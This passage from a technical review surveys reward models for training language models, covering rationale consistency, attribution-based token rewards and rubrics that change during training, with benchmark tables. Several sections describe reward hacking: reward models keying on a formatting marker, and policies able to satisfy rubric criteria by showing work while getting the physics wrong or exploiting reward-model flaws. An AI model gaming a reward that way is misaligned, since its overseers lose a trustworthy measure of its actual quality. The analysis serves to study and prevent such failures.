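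Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the 8,700 pairs from their first stage. They trained one model to imitate only the verdicts and another to imitate the reasoning as well. The model trained with reasoning scored 0.2 points higher on RewardBench, 1.5 higher on RM-Bench and 5.1 higher on RMB. Part of this gain may come from knowledge that Claude and o3 put into the reasoning rather than from reasoning itself.

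The advantage also appears when reward models select answers. Liu and colleagues collected nine comparisons from two studies in which a generative and a scalar reward model shared a base model. The generative model did better in all nine, by 2.4 to 9 percentage points, although many of the figures were read from published graphs. The tasks were mostly mathematics, science and code.

### Results in policy training

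The RRM researchers trained a policy with their reward model in two experiments, while Chen and colleagues did not train one with RM-R1. In the first experiment, a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote eight answers to each question, and RRM 32B compared each answer with four randomly chosen others. The Elo ratings from these 32 comparisons served as rewards for GRPO. The training used no reference answers, and the policy's accuracy rose steadily on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

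In the second experiment, the researchers used Direct Preference Optimization to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 80,000 prompts. They compared training runs in which GPT-4o, RRM 7B or RRM 32B chose the better answer in each pair. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.3 before training, 51.9 after training with GPT-4o's labels, 53.8 with RRM 7B's and 55.4 with RRM 32B's. The margins of error are 2 to 3 points, so RRM's labels were at least about as useful as GPT-4o's, but probably not much better.

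Neither experiment shows whether the written reasons helped the policy. Testing this would require another training run with DirectJudge as the reward. The second experiment used a fixed set of labelled answers, so the policy could not learn to exploit flaws in RRM during training.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model can learn to choose the right answer without judging its quality. Chen and colleagues found an extreme case in a public preference dataset. In about 30% of the pairs, the rejected answer contained a formatting marker that the accepted answer lacked. A model could have labelled all these pairs correctly just by looking for the marker, so the researchers removed the pairs.

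Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure how often a reward model's reasons match those of human experts. They call this rationale consistency and calculate it as follows:

1. They take pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain their preferences. GPT-5 splits each explanation into separate, specific reasons, and the researchers keep examples with three to seven reasons.
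2. The reward model lists five reasons and then gives its verdict.
3. Another language model matches the two lists. Each reason can match only one on the other list, so a vague statement cannot earn credit several times. A match scores between 0 and 1.
4. The total for each example is divided by the number of human reasons, and the average over all examples is the rationale consistency.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts gave four reasons for their judgment: the first answer left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, while the second left out the idea of playing in advance. Both o3 and the smaller o3-mini correctly preferred the second answer. o3 found three of the four reasons, for a score of 75%. o3-mini found none of them and praised the second answer for its emoji and for stating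 that the advertisements were under 100 characters, but did not count the characters in either answer.

Across the whole benchmark, o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models tested scored only about 40% for rationale consistency. A model gets no credit for identifying a real flaw that the experts missed, so a score of 40% does not mean that 60% of its reasons were wrong.

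Wang and colleagues call this problem "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually describes a model that behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. These results show a mismatch between verdicts and reasons, but no evidence of that strategy.

The researchers then trained two Qwen3 reward models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, following the RRM recipe. One version of each received a reward only for correct verdicts. For the other, the reward was

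R = (average precision of the reasons) × (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0)

Average precision is higher when the matching reasons come early in the model's list. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the model matches three of them, in positions 1, 2 and 4. The share of the model's reasons that match, up to each of these positions, is 1, 1 and 0.75. Dividing the sum of these shares by the number of expert reasons, four, gives an average precision of 0.69. If the same matches came in positions 3, 4 and 5, it would be 0.36.

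The table shows rationale consistency before and after training, on HelpSteer3 and on a separate set of creative-writing examples.

| Training reward | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Verdict only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons in which the model praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the reasons reduced that share to almost zero. Consistency improved by a large margin on HelpSteer3, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing.

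The models that gave better reasons also gave more accurate verdicts. Compared with training on verdicts alone, accuracy on JudgeBench, which tests judges on difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, rose from 70.0% to 79.1% for the smaller model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger one. On RM-Bench, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points. The human reasons contain information that a preference label lacks. They may also reduce saturation in GRPO, because judgments with the same correct verdict can still earn different rewards.

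Wang and colleagues also used the larger reward models to train a policy, which they tested on a newer version of Arena-Hard.

| Reward model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before this training) | 12.6 | 41.1 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 19.1 | 62.0 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 21.2 | 69.1 |

The margins of error are about two points, so the 7-point gain in creative writing is convincing, but the 2-point gain on hard prompts could be noise. This comparison is still better evidence than the RRM experiments, because its two reward models differed only in their training reward.

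The method needs people to write and check reasons, which limits how far it can scale. Trainers also can't reward the reasons alone, because in experiments that did so, the model's verdicts stopped following from its reasons.

Rationale consistency also does not show that the reasons caused the verdict. A model could reach its verdict first and then list the reasons an expert would probably give. Kim and colleagues tested for this in chess by altering the written analysis and checking whether the final move changed. A trainer can test a reward model the same way, by replacing its decisive reason with the opposite claim and letting the model finish the judgment. If the verdict rarely changes, the written reasons are a poor guide to what the reward measures.

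### Splitting a score among the words

Attribution methods can explain the scores of scalar reward models, which output only a number. These methods hide some of the words in an answer and measure how the score changes. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. A word's value is the average amount it adds to the score, over every order in which the words could be revealed. LIME uses the reward model to score copies of the answer with different words hidden, then fits a linear formula to those scores, with one coefficient for each word.

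Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, give a small example. A reward model scores "I like apples" at 2.1 and a fully hidden sentence at 0. The partly hidden versions score as follows:

- "I": 0.3
- "like": 0.5
- "apples": 1.2
- "I like": 0.9
- "I" and "apples": 1.3
- "like apples": 1.7

The next table shows how much each word adds in each of the six possible orders.

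| Order in which the words appear | I | like | apples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, like, apples | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| I, apples, like | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| like, I, apples | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| like, apples, I | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| apples, I, like | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| apples, like, I | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| **Average** | **0.317** | **0.617** | **1.167** | **2.1** |

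The three averages add up to the original score, apart from rounding. An exact calculation requires a score for every combination of words, or 8 scores for three words and more than a million for 20. Koo and colleagues use a related method whose computation grows with the square of the answer's length.

They then turn the attributions into rewards for individual tokens. Ordinary PPO training gives the whole score to the last token. Their method uses a softmax to convert the attributions into shares that sum to 1, then multiplies each share by the score. In the example, the three words would receive 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05. The training code can also mix these rewards with the original one. If 80% of the score is divided by attribution and the remaining 20% is added to the last word's reward, the rewards become 0.36, 0.48 and 1.26.

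The softmax makes every share positive, so a word that lowers a positive score still earns a reward, though a smaller one. If the overall score is negative, the most helpful word receives the largest penalty. The average scores in these experiments were positive, but anyone using a reward model with a different scale would need to check whether its scores are positive.

Koo and colleagues prove that using additive attributions such as SHAP and LIME as token rewards preserves the optimal policy. Their proof treats the running total of attributions as a "potential" and rewards each token for the change in it. If future rewards are not discounted, the token rewards for each answer add up to its original score. Every policy then has the same average reward as before, so the best policy under the original reward remains the best. The token rewards can still affect how quickly training finds that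 policy and which policy a short run reaches.

The researchers choose the weights with Bayesian optimisation, a search method for settings that take a lot of computation to test. In each of 25 trials, they train the policy briefly with one set of weights and measure its average reward on held-out questions. A statistical model uses these results to pick promising weights for the next trial. The best weights then stay fixed for a full training run. The search uses the same reward model as training, so it adds no independent information about which answers are good.

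The table shows how often some of the resulting policies beat the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The columns are for two sets of chat training data.

| Token rewards | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (whole score at the end) | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| SHAP, weight set by hand | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| LIME, weight set by hand | 54.4% | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, weights from the search | 56.3% | 64.8% |
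| SHAP, LIME and attention, weights from the search | 51.0% | 59.6% |

"Attention" here means splitting the score according to the reward model's internal attention weights. Combining SHAP and LIME worked well on both datasets. All six combinations that used the search beat the ordinary reward on HH-RLHF, but only three did on UltraFeedback. Adding attention should not have hurt, since the search could have given it a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues think 25 trials were too few to find the best weights. Token rewards also made PPO's value estimates more stable, but the experiments included no training on reasoning tasks.

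Attribution can reveal a faulty reward, but it does not correct it. If a reward model overrates apologies, SHAP may show that the word "sorry" contributes a large part of the score. Using that attribution as a token reward would push the policy directly towards the word. The proof that the optimal policy stays the same also applies to faulty reward models.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) used SHAP and LIME to inspect reward models trained on HH-RLHF. It found that the scores depended more on safety in context and supportive framing than on isolated keywords. Adding four measured features (length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt) improved the reward models. The area under the ROC curve, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84.

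### The cost of written reasons

Liu and colleagues report that generative reward models are about five times slower than scalar ones in fairly controlled comparisons. The gap can be much larger on difficult reasoning tasks, where a generative model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before giving a score. A model that writes 1,000 tokens produces about 1,000 times as much output as a scalar model that returns one number, but the difference in computing time is smaller because both models have to process the question and the answer.

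Comparing answers in pairs adds to the compute required. In the RRM experiment, each group of eight answers required 32 judgments, although comparing every pair once would have taken only 28. If judgments and answers were the same length, the reward model would generate four times as much text as the policy.

Chen and colleagues suggest running the reward model on one batch while the policy generates the next. The waiting time is then that of the slower step rather than the sum of both, although the total computation stays the same. Another option is to score most answers with a scalar model and send only uncertain cases to the generative one.

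The extra computation is easiest to justify for reasoning questions without reference answers, where written reasoning improved accuracy most. For chat, DirectJudge was about as accurate as RRM, so a model that gives only a verdict is a sensible first choice. The main exception is when human reasons are available for training, since rewarding those reasons clearly improved the policy's creative writing.

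## Scoring criteria that change during training

RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM generate new criteria for each question, but their weights stay frozen, so they don't adapt as the policy masters particular criteria. Several methods from 2026 revise the criteria during training, using the policy's latest answers to identify which criteria still separate better answers from worse ones.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

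For a rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria, the simplest formula is

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose a rubric for a mechanics problem gives a weight of 5 to the final speed with its unit, 3 to the energy equation and 2 to a reason for ignoring friction. An answer that meets only the first two criteria gets a reward of 0.8.

A criterion saturates when every sampled answer meets it. It then adds the same amount to every score, and subtracting the group mean cancels that amount. If all eight answers to the mechanics problem give the speed and the equation but only four mention friction, the rewards are 1.0 and 0.8. GRPO turns them into advantages of +1 and −1, so the least important criterion determines the entire update. Once all eight mention friction, every criterion for the question is saturated, even if some derivations are sloppy.

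### How common saturation is

In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) counted how often all the answers to a question got the same score. They trained one Qwen3-8B model both to answer questions and to write rubrics, switching between the two tasks on a fixed schedule. A small frozen judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single score. The counts below are for 100 fixed prompts.

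| Training step | Groups with equal scores |
|---|---|
| 200 | 32% |
| 400 | 27% |
| 600 | 27% |
| 800 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 44% |

The jump at the end comes from one checkpoint and only 100 prompts, so it may not be a trend. But more than a quarter of the groups gave no signal at any checkpoint, even though the rubric writer was still learning. Training a rubric writer on a schedule is therefore not enough to prevent ties.

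The researchers' method, RACE, switches to rubric training only when the answers within many groups have high and nearly equal scores, and switches back when the rubrics stop improving. It also leaves groups with nearly equal scores out of the policy update. If the answers in such a group clearly differ, RACE saves the highest- and lowest-scoring ones and later rewards the rubric writer for widening the gap between their scores.

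Under RACE, 24.5% of 32,653 groups had equal scores. In 95.5% of these groups, every answer scored at least 0.8, so their rubrics were almost always too easy rather than too strict. The 24.5% is not directly comparable with the 44%, because the prompts were different and the RACE run ended at step 700.

RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3 for the fixed schedule and 71.0 for static rubrics written by GPT-4.1. More than half of its lead over the fixed schedule came from two benchmarks, and its lead on GSM8K was 0.1 points. Chen and colleagues took the baseline scores from earlier reports instead of rerunning those methods.

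A rubric score near its ceiling can still be useful. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen agent on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps in which the agent completes tasks by writing code. The rewards came only from rubrics, not AppWorld's own success tests. With a fixed rubric of 21 criteria, the pass rate reached the mid-90s within about 25 steps and averaged 94.8% and 95.8% in two runs. With criteria written from the agent's latest attempts, the averages were 66.9% and 74.2%.

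The lower figures are by design. The rubric writer is prompted to produce criteria that some attempt will probably fail, and the code discards any that no attempt failed. When the researchers rescored one changing-rubric run against the fixed rubric, 91.3% of the verdicts were passes, so the agent had still learned most of what the fixed rubric covers.

The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed.

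| Reward | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 69.4 | 49.7 |
| AppWorld's own tests | 80.0 | 59.9 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 |
| Fixed rubric with step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 |
| Changing rubric | 82.1 | 59.3 |
| Changing rubric with step credit | 85.3 | 61.5 |

The fixed rubric raised success on standard tasks by 11.7 points, even though it was close to saturation for most of the run. Random rewards alone reached 74.0. Changing the criteria added only 1.0 point on standard tasks and lowered success on harder ones by 1.2. Each variant had a single training run, so differences this small could be noise.

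The best results came from combining changing criteria with step credit. For each verdict, the judge names the steps of the attempt that led to it. The quality of a step is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it. The code then replaces the attempt's overall advantage A with a separate advantage for each step:

step advantage = A · (N · w) / (n · Σw)

N is the number of tokens in all steps, and n is the number in the current step. The weight w is the step's quality if A is positive, and 1 minus the quality if A is negative. Take an attempt with A = +1 and steps of 100, 200 and 100 tokens, with qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Ordinary GRPO gives every token +1. Step credit gives each token in the three steps +2.67, +0.67 and 0 respectively, which keeps the total the same. Gandhi and colleagues think step credit works better with changing criteria because these criteria are specific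 enough to be matched to particular steps.

### One update cycle in DynamicRubric

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, alternates between training the model that writes the rubrics and training the policy. Both start as copies of Qwen3-8B.

1. The current policy writes eight answers to a question.
2. The rubric writer reads the question and all eight answers. It then writes yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5.
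3. A frozen language model checks every answer against every criterion.
4. The code rewards the rubric writer for separating the answers. This reward is the weighted average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that meet a criterion. A criterion that all eight answers meet earns 0, and one that four of them meet earns the maximum of 0.25.
5. The code applies the same rubric to seven other answers to the question, which already have a ranking from best to worst. The rubric writer has not seen these answers. It earns a second reward if their scores follow the ranking.
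6. After many such updates, the code freezes the rubric writer. The policy writes fresh answers, the rubric writer produces criteria for them, and GRPO trains the policy on the resulting scores.

The next cycle starts with answers from the improved policy.

The fifth step is needed because the reward in the fourth has no direction. If four of eight answers contain a table, "contains a table" earns the full 0.25 whether or not tables help, and "contains no table" earns the same. The second reward is

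Σ log σ(S_i − S_j) / ((j − i) · 2^(i−1))

where S_i is the rubric's score for the answer ranked i, and the sum covers every pair in which i ranks above j. The pair in first and second place counts fully, while first against third counts half, so the rubric writer gains most by getting the top of the ranking right.

Across six preference tests, the rubrics picked out the best answer an average of 58.1% of the time with both rewards, 56.9% without the ranked answers and 52.7% without the separation reward. The loss without ranked answers is surprisingly small, but these tests count ties as errors. Before training, the rubric writer scored 36.4% on JudgeBench, where guessing between two answers would give 50%. Part of the improvement from training therefore comes from producing fewer ties.

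A physics question from JudgeBench illustrates how training changes the criteria. The task is to choose the approximate angular momentum of Hurricane Florence from ten options. One answer treats the storm as a disk and chooses the right option. The other uses a rotation rate of about one turn per minute, which is far too fast, and chooses the wrong option. The untrained rubric writer's criteria were giving the chosen letter in the required format, reasoning step by step, using the correct formula and staying focused on the question. Both answers met these criteria and scored 15 points. The trained writer's criteria included stating the disk approximation, deriving the rotation rate from wind speed and comparing the result with the options. Under these criteria, the right answer scored 53 and the wrong one 24.

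None of the published criteria tests whether the rotation rate is realistic. The rubric writer is instructed to avoid criteria that need outside knowledge to check, so its criteria mostly test whether the response shows its work. A policy could learn to list every quantity and approximation and still get the physics wrong.

Policies trained with DynamicRubric also improved on MATH500, MMLU-Pro science questions and CodeScope programming tasks, although their training prompts were general chat requests. The researchers compared these policies only with the initial policy, so a fixed rubric might have produced the same gains.

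The chat results include a fixed rubric written by a 235-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy's win rate was 58.5% with the fixed rubric and 67.1% with DynamicRubric. The two rubric writers differed in size, in training and in whether they saw the answers, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

A closer test compared the first-round rubric writer with the updated one by using each to continue training the same policy. The updated writer gave better results on all four chat and writing benchmarks. It had also trained for longer, but extra training on the initial policy's answers sometimes made the rubric writer less accurate, so it seems to matter which policy the answers come from. Policy training with DynamicRubric took about three times as many GPU-hours as training with a rule-based reward.

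### Who writes the criteria and what checks them

DynamicRubric depends on ranked answers to tell useful criteria from irrelevant ones. Other methods check their criteria differently. RLCER (February 2026), a method for self-evolving rubrics on reasoning chains, relies on known final answers. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) uses a frozen copy of the policy as a checker. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, June 2026), a separate method from a different group, uses a ready-made rubric as a guide.

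| Method | Who writes the criteria | What validates them |
|---|---|---|
| RLCER | The policy, in a second role | Whether answers that meet a criterion tend to be correct |
| EvoRubric | The policy, in a second role, after reading its own answers | A frozen copy of the initial policy, and agreement among several rubrics |
| EvoRubrics | A separate adapter on the same language model, from the question alone | Similarity to a ready-made rubric, and whether the criteria help the policy revise its answers |

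RLCER has the strongest evidence because the policy cannot change the reference answers. But a feature can correlate with correct answers without making them correct. For example, if wrong solutions tend to ramble, a criterion that rewards brevity would pass the test. RLCER also requires many judgments. According to Chen and colleagues, it writes one rubric per answer and scores every answer against every rubric, so eight answers need 64 judgments.

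EvoRubric is for tasks without known answers. For each question, the policy writes eight answers and four candidate rubrics. A frozen copy of the policy rejects criteria that are factually wrong, redundant or unsupported by the question, and a separate frozen model scores the answers using the remaining criteria. A rubric earns reward for having valid criteria, separating the answers and agreeing with the other three rubrics. Agreement doesn't prove that a rubric is right, because all four come from the same model.

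The validity check reduced the number of invalid criteria and improved the policy's score. Three annotators reviewed the criteria that remained at the end of training for 20 medical questions and found 8 of 157 invalid with the check, compared with 75 of 192 without it. On the medical benchmark LLMEval-Med, the policy scored 49.3 before training, 53.8 after training with the check, and 47.8 after training without it.

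EvoRubrics updates both the rubric writer and the policy at every training step. The rubric writer earns reward for criteria that distinguish between answers, cover different topics and resemble the ready-made rubric. The policy then revises its answers using the new criteria, and the rubric writer also earns reward for how much the answers improve, as measured by the ready-made rubric.

### Replacing only the saturated criteria

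Rewriting the whole rubric can discard criteria that still work. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a criterion only when all eight sampled answers get full marks on it, and replaces at most three at a time. GPT-5.4 compares the answers and writes the new criteria. The judge then scores the same eight answers against the new criteria, and the policy update uses those scores immediately.

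In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy was trained to write video scripts. In one case, every script for a ghost story contained all the elements the user had asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script's ending accounted for all the clues, and two accounted for only some. Another revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

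The table works through these four scripts. For illustration, each criterion is worth 2 points, and two other criteria stay in the rubric.

| Script's ending | Other two criteria | Old criterion: elements present | Old total | New criterion: events explained | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains everything | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Explains some events | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Ghost is a fear of failure | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
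| Explains some events | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Before the replacement, the fear-of-failure script has an advantage of +1.41 and the fully explained script has 0. Afterwards the two values swap, so training reinforces the script that makes sense.

The new criteria broke the tie among the eight scripts in 78% of updates, but the tie remained in the rest. GPT-5.4 scored the trained policies' scripts on twelve fixed measures, with a maximum of 100 points. The policy scored 63.7 before training.

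| Method | Separate rubric for each request | One rubric for each type of video |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| Earlier adaptive method | 70.4 (RLER) | 71.6 (MPO) |
| RARE | 75.8 | 73.9 |

Two earlier methods, RLER and MPO, both did worse than fixed criteria. RLER keeps the initial criteria and adds those on which scores vary most, while MPO regularly rewrites the shared rubric. The best version of RARE used criteria about flaws in the current scripts, whereas criteria about desirable qualities gave a score of only 74.0.

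GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded the results, which could bias the grades towards RARE. But human raters also preferred RARE's scripts in a blind comparison of 60 pairs. Most raters chose the RARE script in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric script in 13.

These full runs differ in many rubric revisions. To isolate the effect of one, Tian and colleagues saved the policy just before the first revision of each shared rubric. They continued training from that checkpoint twice, once with the old rubric and once with the revised one. Both branches started with the same optimiser state and random state, and used the same order of training data. Averaged over three types of video, the revised rubric's advantage grew from 0.12 points after 5 steps to 0.79 after 20.

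This is the strongest direct evidence that changing a rubric can improve training, because nothing else differed at the start. However, the effect is small, and the experiment covers only one revision per type of video. It also tested the shared rubric, not the more successful version with a rubric for each request, and did not involve reasoning tasks.

In EvoRubric's experiments, changing the criteria during training achieved little by itself. One baseline used an untrained model of the policy's size to revise the criteria. Across five benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 53.19 with these revisions and 52.90 with a fixed rubric. For the 14-billion-parameter policy, the averages were 59.07 and 59.05. EvoRubric itself, which trains the rubric writer, averaged 56.28 with the smaller policy and 61.13 with the larger one.

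A stronger rubric writer helped on one of two medical benchmarks. The smaller policy scored 42.3 on HealthBench when GPT-4.1 revised the criteria, compared with 38.9 with the fixed rubric. It scored about 52.9 on LLMEval-Med with either rubric. New criteria are therefore unlikely to help much unless the model that writes them is strong or trained for the task.

### How changing criteria can mislead training

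A criterion can separate answers by an irrelevant trait. Without its validity check, EvoRubric kept criteria that demanded a certain length or style for no good reason. RACE has a subtler weakness, because the old rubric decides which of two saved answers counts as better. If the old rubric scored the worse answer slightly higher, RACE rewards the rubric writer for increasing that answer's lead. If the scores were equal, a tie-breaking rule picks the winner. About 5% of the saved pairs were close to a tie.

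On reasoning tasks, a trainer can test new criteria on questions with known answers. Correct solutions should meet a criterion more often than wrong solutions to the same question. A criterion that fails this test may still be worth keeping if it measures something else the trainer wants, such as clarity, but it should count for little in the score.

Criteria can also drift from the original aim. Ding and colleagues tested this by removing the ready-made rubric from EvoRubrics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions and evaluated it on two medical benchmarks, one for conversation and one for instruction following.

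| Policy | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| After fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Fixed ready-made rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without the ready-made rubric | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

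Without the ready-made rubric, the policy kept most of its gain on HealthBench, the source of its training questions, but scored below the original model on every other test. The fixed rubrics led to a similar decline, so changing criteria are not the only cause. Each result comes from a single run, and the same model judged responses in both training and testing.

A third problem is that scores from different stages of training aren't comparable. In the ghost-story example, the average reward drops from 0.83 to 0.67 when the criterion changes, even though the scripts are the same. GRPO can handle this as long as the judge scores the whole group with the same rubric, but PPO's critic learned to predict rewards under the old criteria.

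Changing the rubric during training also makes the reward curve useless as a warning sign, because a falling reward may mean either that the policy has become worse or that the rubric has become harder. Trainers can tell these apart by regularly scoring new answers to a fixed set of questions with the original rubric, as Gandhi and colleagues did with their 21 criteria.

### Keeping a permanent core of criteria

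EvoRubric never removes its initial criteria. The policy's reward is the score on these criteria plus the score on the changing criteria, minus a penalty for excessive length. Each score ranges from −1 to 1, so the new criteria cannot outweigh the initial ones, however many are added.

A core criterion has no effect on the update while every answer meets it, but keeping it allows GRPO to penalize later failures. If one of eight answers fails the criterion and the answers are otherwise equal, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.65. If the trainer had deleted the criterion, the advantage would be zero.

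Later lapses are common, because a policy can give eight perfect answers without reliably meeting the criteria. At the end of RARE's training, Tian and colleagues sampled eight new answers for each of 940 earlier replacements and scored them on the criteria that RARE had removed. In about a third of cases, at least one answer fell short of full marks, so the removed criteria could still have provided a useful training signal.

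Keeping a core of criteria does not guarantee better results, since RLER also keeps its initial criteria and did worse than a fixed rubric. Guan and colleagues did not test EvoRubric without its core, so it is unknown how much of EvoRubric's success depends on the core.

For reasoning tasks with known answers, the natural choice of core criterion is whether the final answer is correct, with more than half of the total weight, as in EAPO.

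## Fitting the reward to several subject domains

A correct final answer works as a core criterion in mathematics, but developers usually train a policy on several subjects at once, and a reward model built for one subject may be of little use in the others.

### A mathematics reward model in other subjects

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematics process reward models on about 150 questions from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question. The baseline was a majority vote, which picks the most common answer. Weighted majority voting counts each solution in proportion to a score, which in this test was the lowest score the process reward model gave to any step in the solution.

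Suppose three solutions choose option B, with worst-step scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two choose option C, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. B wins the ordinary vote by three to two, but C wins the weighted vote by 1.5 to 0.7.

The table shows the accuracy of the ordinary vote and how many percentage points each reward model added.

| Subject | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
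| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.67 | +0.20 |

In law, 0.35 points equals about half a question, so the Qwen model's scores made almost no difference. Math-Shepherd's 1.31 points equal about two questions.

Weighted voting is a lenient test, because a reward model that gives every solution the same score reproduces the majority vote. Best-of-N selection depends on the scores alone, which is closer to how reinforcement learning uses them. With best-of-N selection, the public mathematics reward models failed to beat majority voting even in subjects close to mathematics, such as physics and engineering.

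Zeng and colleagues then trained a reward model, VersaPRM, on all 14 subjects. They collected 84,098 solutions to other MMLU-Pro questions and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model mark the first bad step in each. In a manual check, the researchers agreed with 83% of the labels on solutions marked fully correct and 70% of those on solutions marked faulty. When they removed the reference answer and the definition of a bad step from the labelling prompt, agreement on solutions marked fully correct fell to 7%.

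VersaPRM beat the mathematics models in every subject. In law it improved on majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. (That comparison probably used more than 16 solutions per question, which would explain why the Qwen figure is higher than in the table.)

Some of this gain could have come from learning the benchmark's format, so the researchers trained two more versions on equal amounts of data, one with only mathematics questions and the other with a random mix of subjects. The mixed version did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so the variety of subjects itself helped. However, all the test questions came from the same benchmark as the training questions, and the experiments did not use VersaPRM to train a policy.

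### Reading different parts of the answer

Another approach changes how the reward model computes a score from an answer's tokens. A scalar reward model usually uses the internal representation of the last token. Miao, Liang and Du (2026) argue in *AdaJudge* that this suits mathematics, where a wrong final number can make the whole answer wrong, but can miss dangerous advice that ends with a sensible warning. Averaging over all the tokens captures the dangerous advice but reduces the influence of the wrong number on the score.

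AdaJudge computes three scores: one from the last token, one from the average, and one from a weighted average that learns which tokens to emphasise. A small network called a router reads the question and the answer and sets the weights:

reward = π_last · s_last + π_mean · s_mean + π_att · s_att

The weights π sum to 1. Suppose a dangerous answer with a safe ending gets scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. Weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 would give it a reward of 0.71, while weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 would give it 0.29. The router learns from ordinary preference labels, so the questions don't need to be labeled by subject.

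Miao and colleagues compared AdaJudge with fixed readouts, using the same starting models and the same 40,500 preference pairs. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench.

| Model and readout | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, last token | 61.5 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 80.8 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, average | 62.8 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, AdaJudge | 68.3 | 68.9 | 61.6 | 84.5 | 70.8 |
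| Qwen3-8B, last token | 63.0 | 66.6 | 59.5 | 79.9 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, average | 60.6 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 82.6 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdaJudge | 66.9 | 68.0 | 61.9 | 87.5 | 71.1 |

AdaJudge had the best overall score with both models, but with the smaller one it lost more than 6 points on code. The results only partly support the explanation. Averaging beat using the last token on safety, but the two were within 0.6 points of each other on mathematics. AdaJudge also has layers that refine the representations before it computes the three scores. The fixed readouts lack these layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the router.

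### Using labels from another domain

VersaPRM and AdaJudge both need labelled examples from the kinds of task they will score. An uncertainty estimate can flag an unfamiliar domain but does not supply the missing labels. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, try to use labels from a domain that has plenty instead. Their method, DIAL, needs labelled pairs from this source domain but only unlabelled text from the target domain.

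DIAL puts two small networks on top of one language model. The reward head learns the source preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. The critic learns to tell source text from target text by their internal representations, while the language model learns to make them indistinguishable. The measure of their difference is the Wasserstein distance W, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set of representations into the other. Wu and Choudhury prove the bound

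target error ≤ source error + K · W / 2

where K limits how quickly the reward can change as its input changes. The two training losses aim to reduce the two terms on the right.
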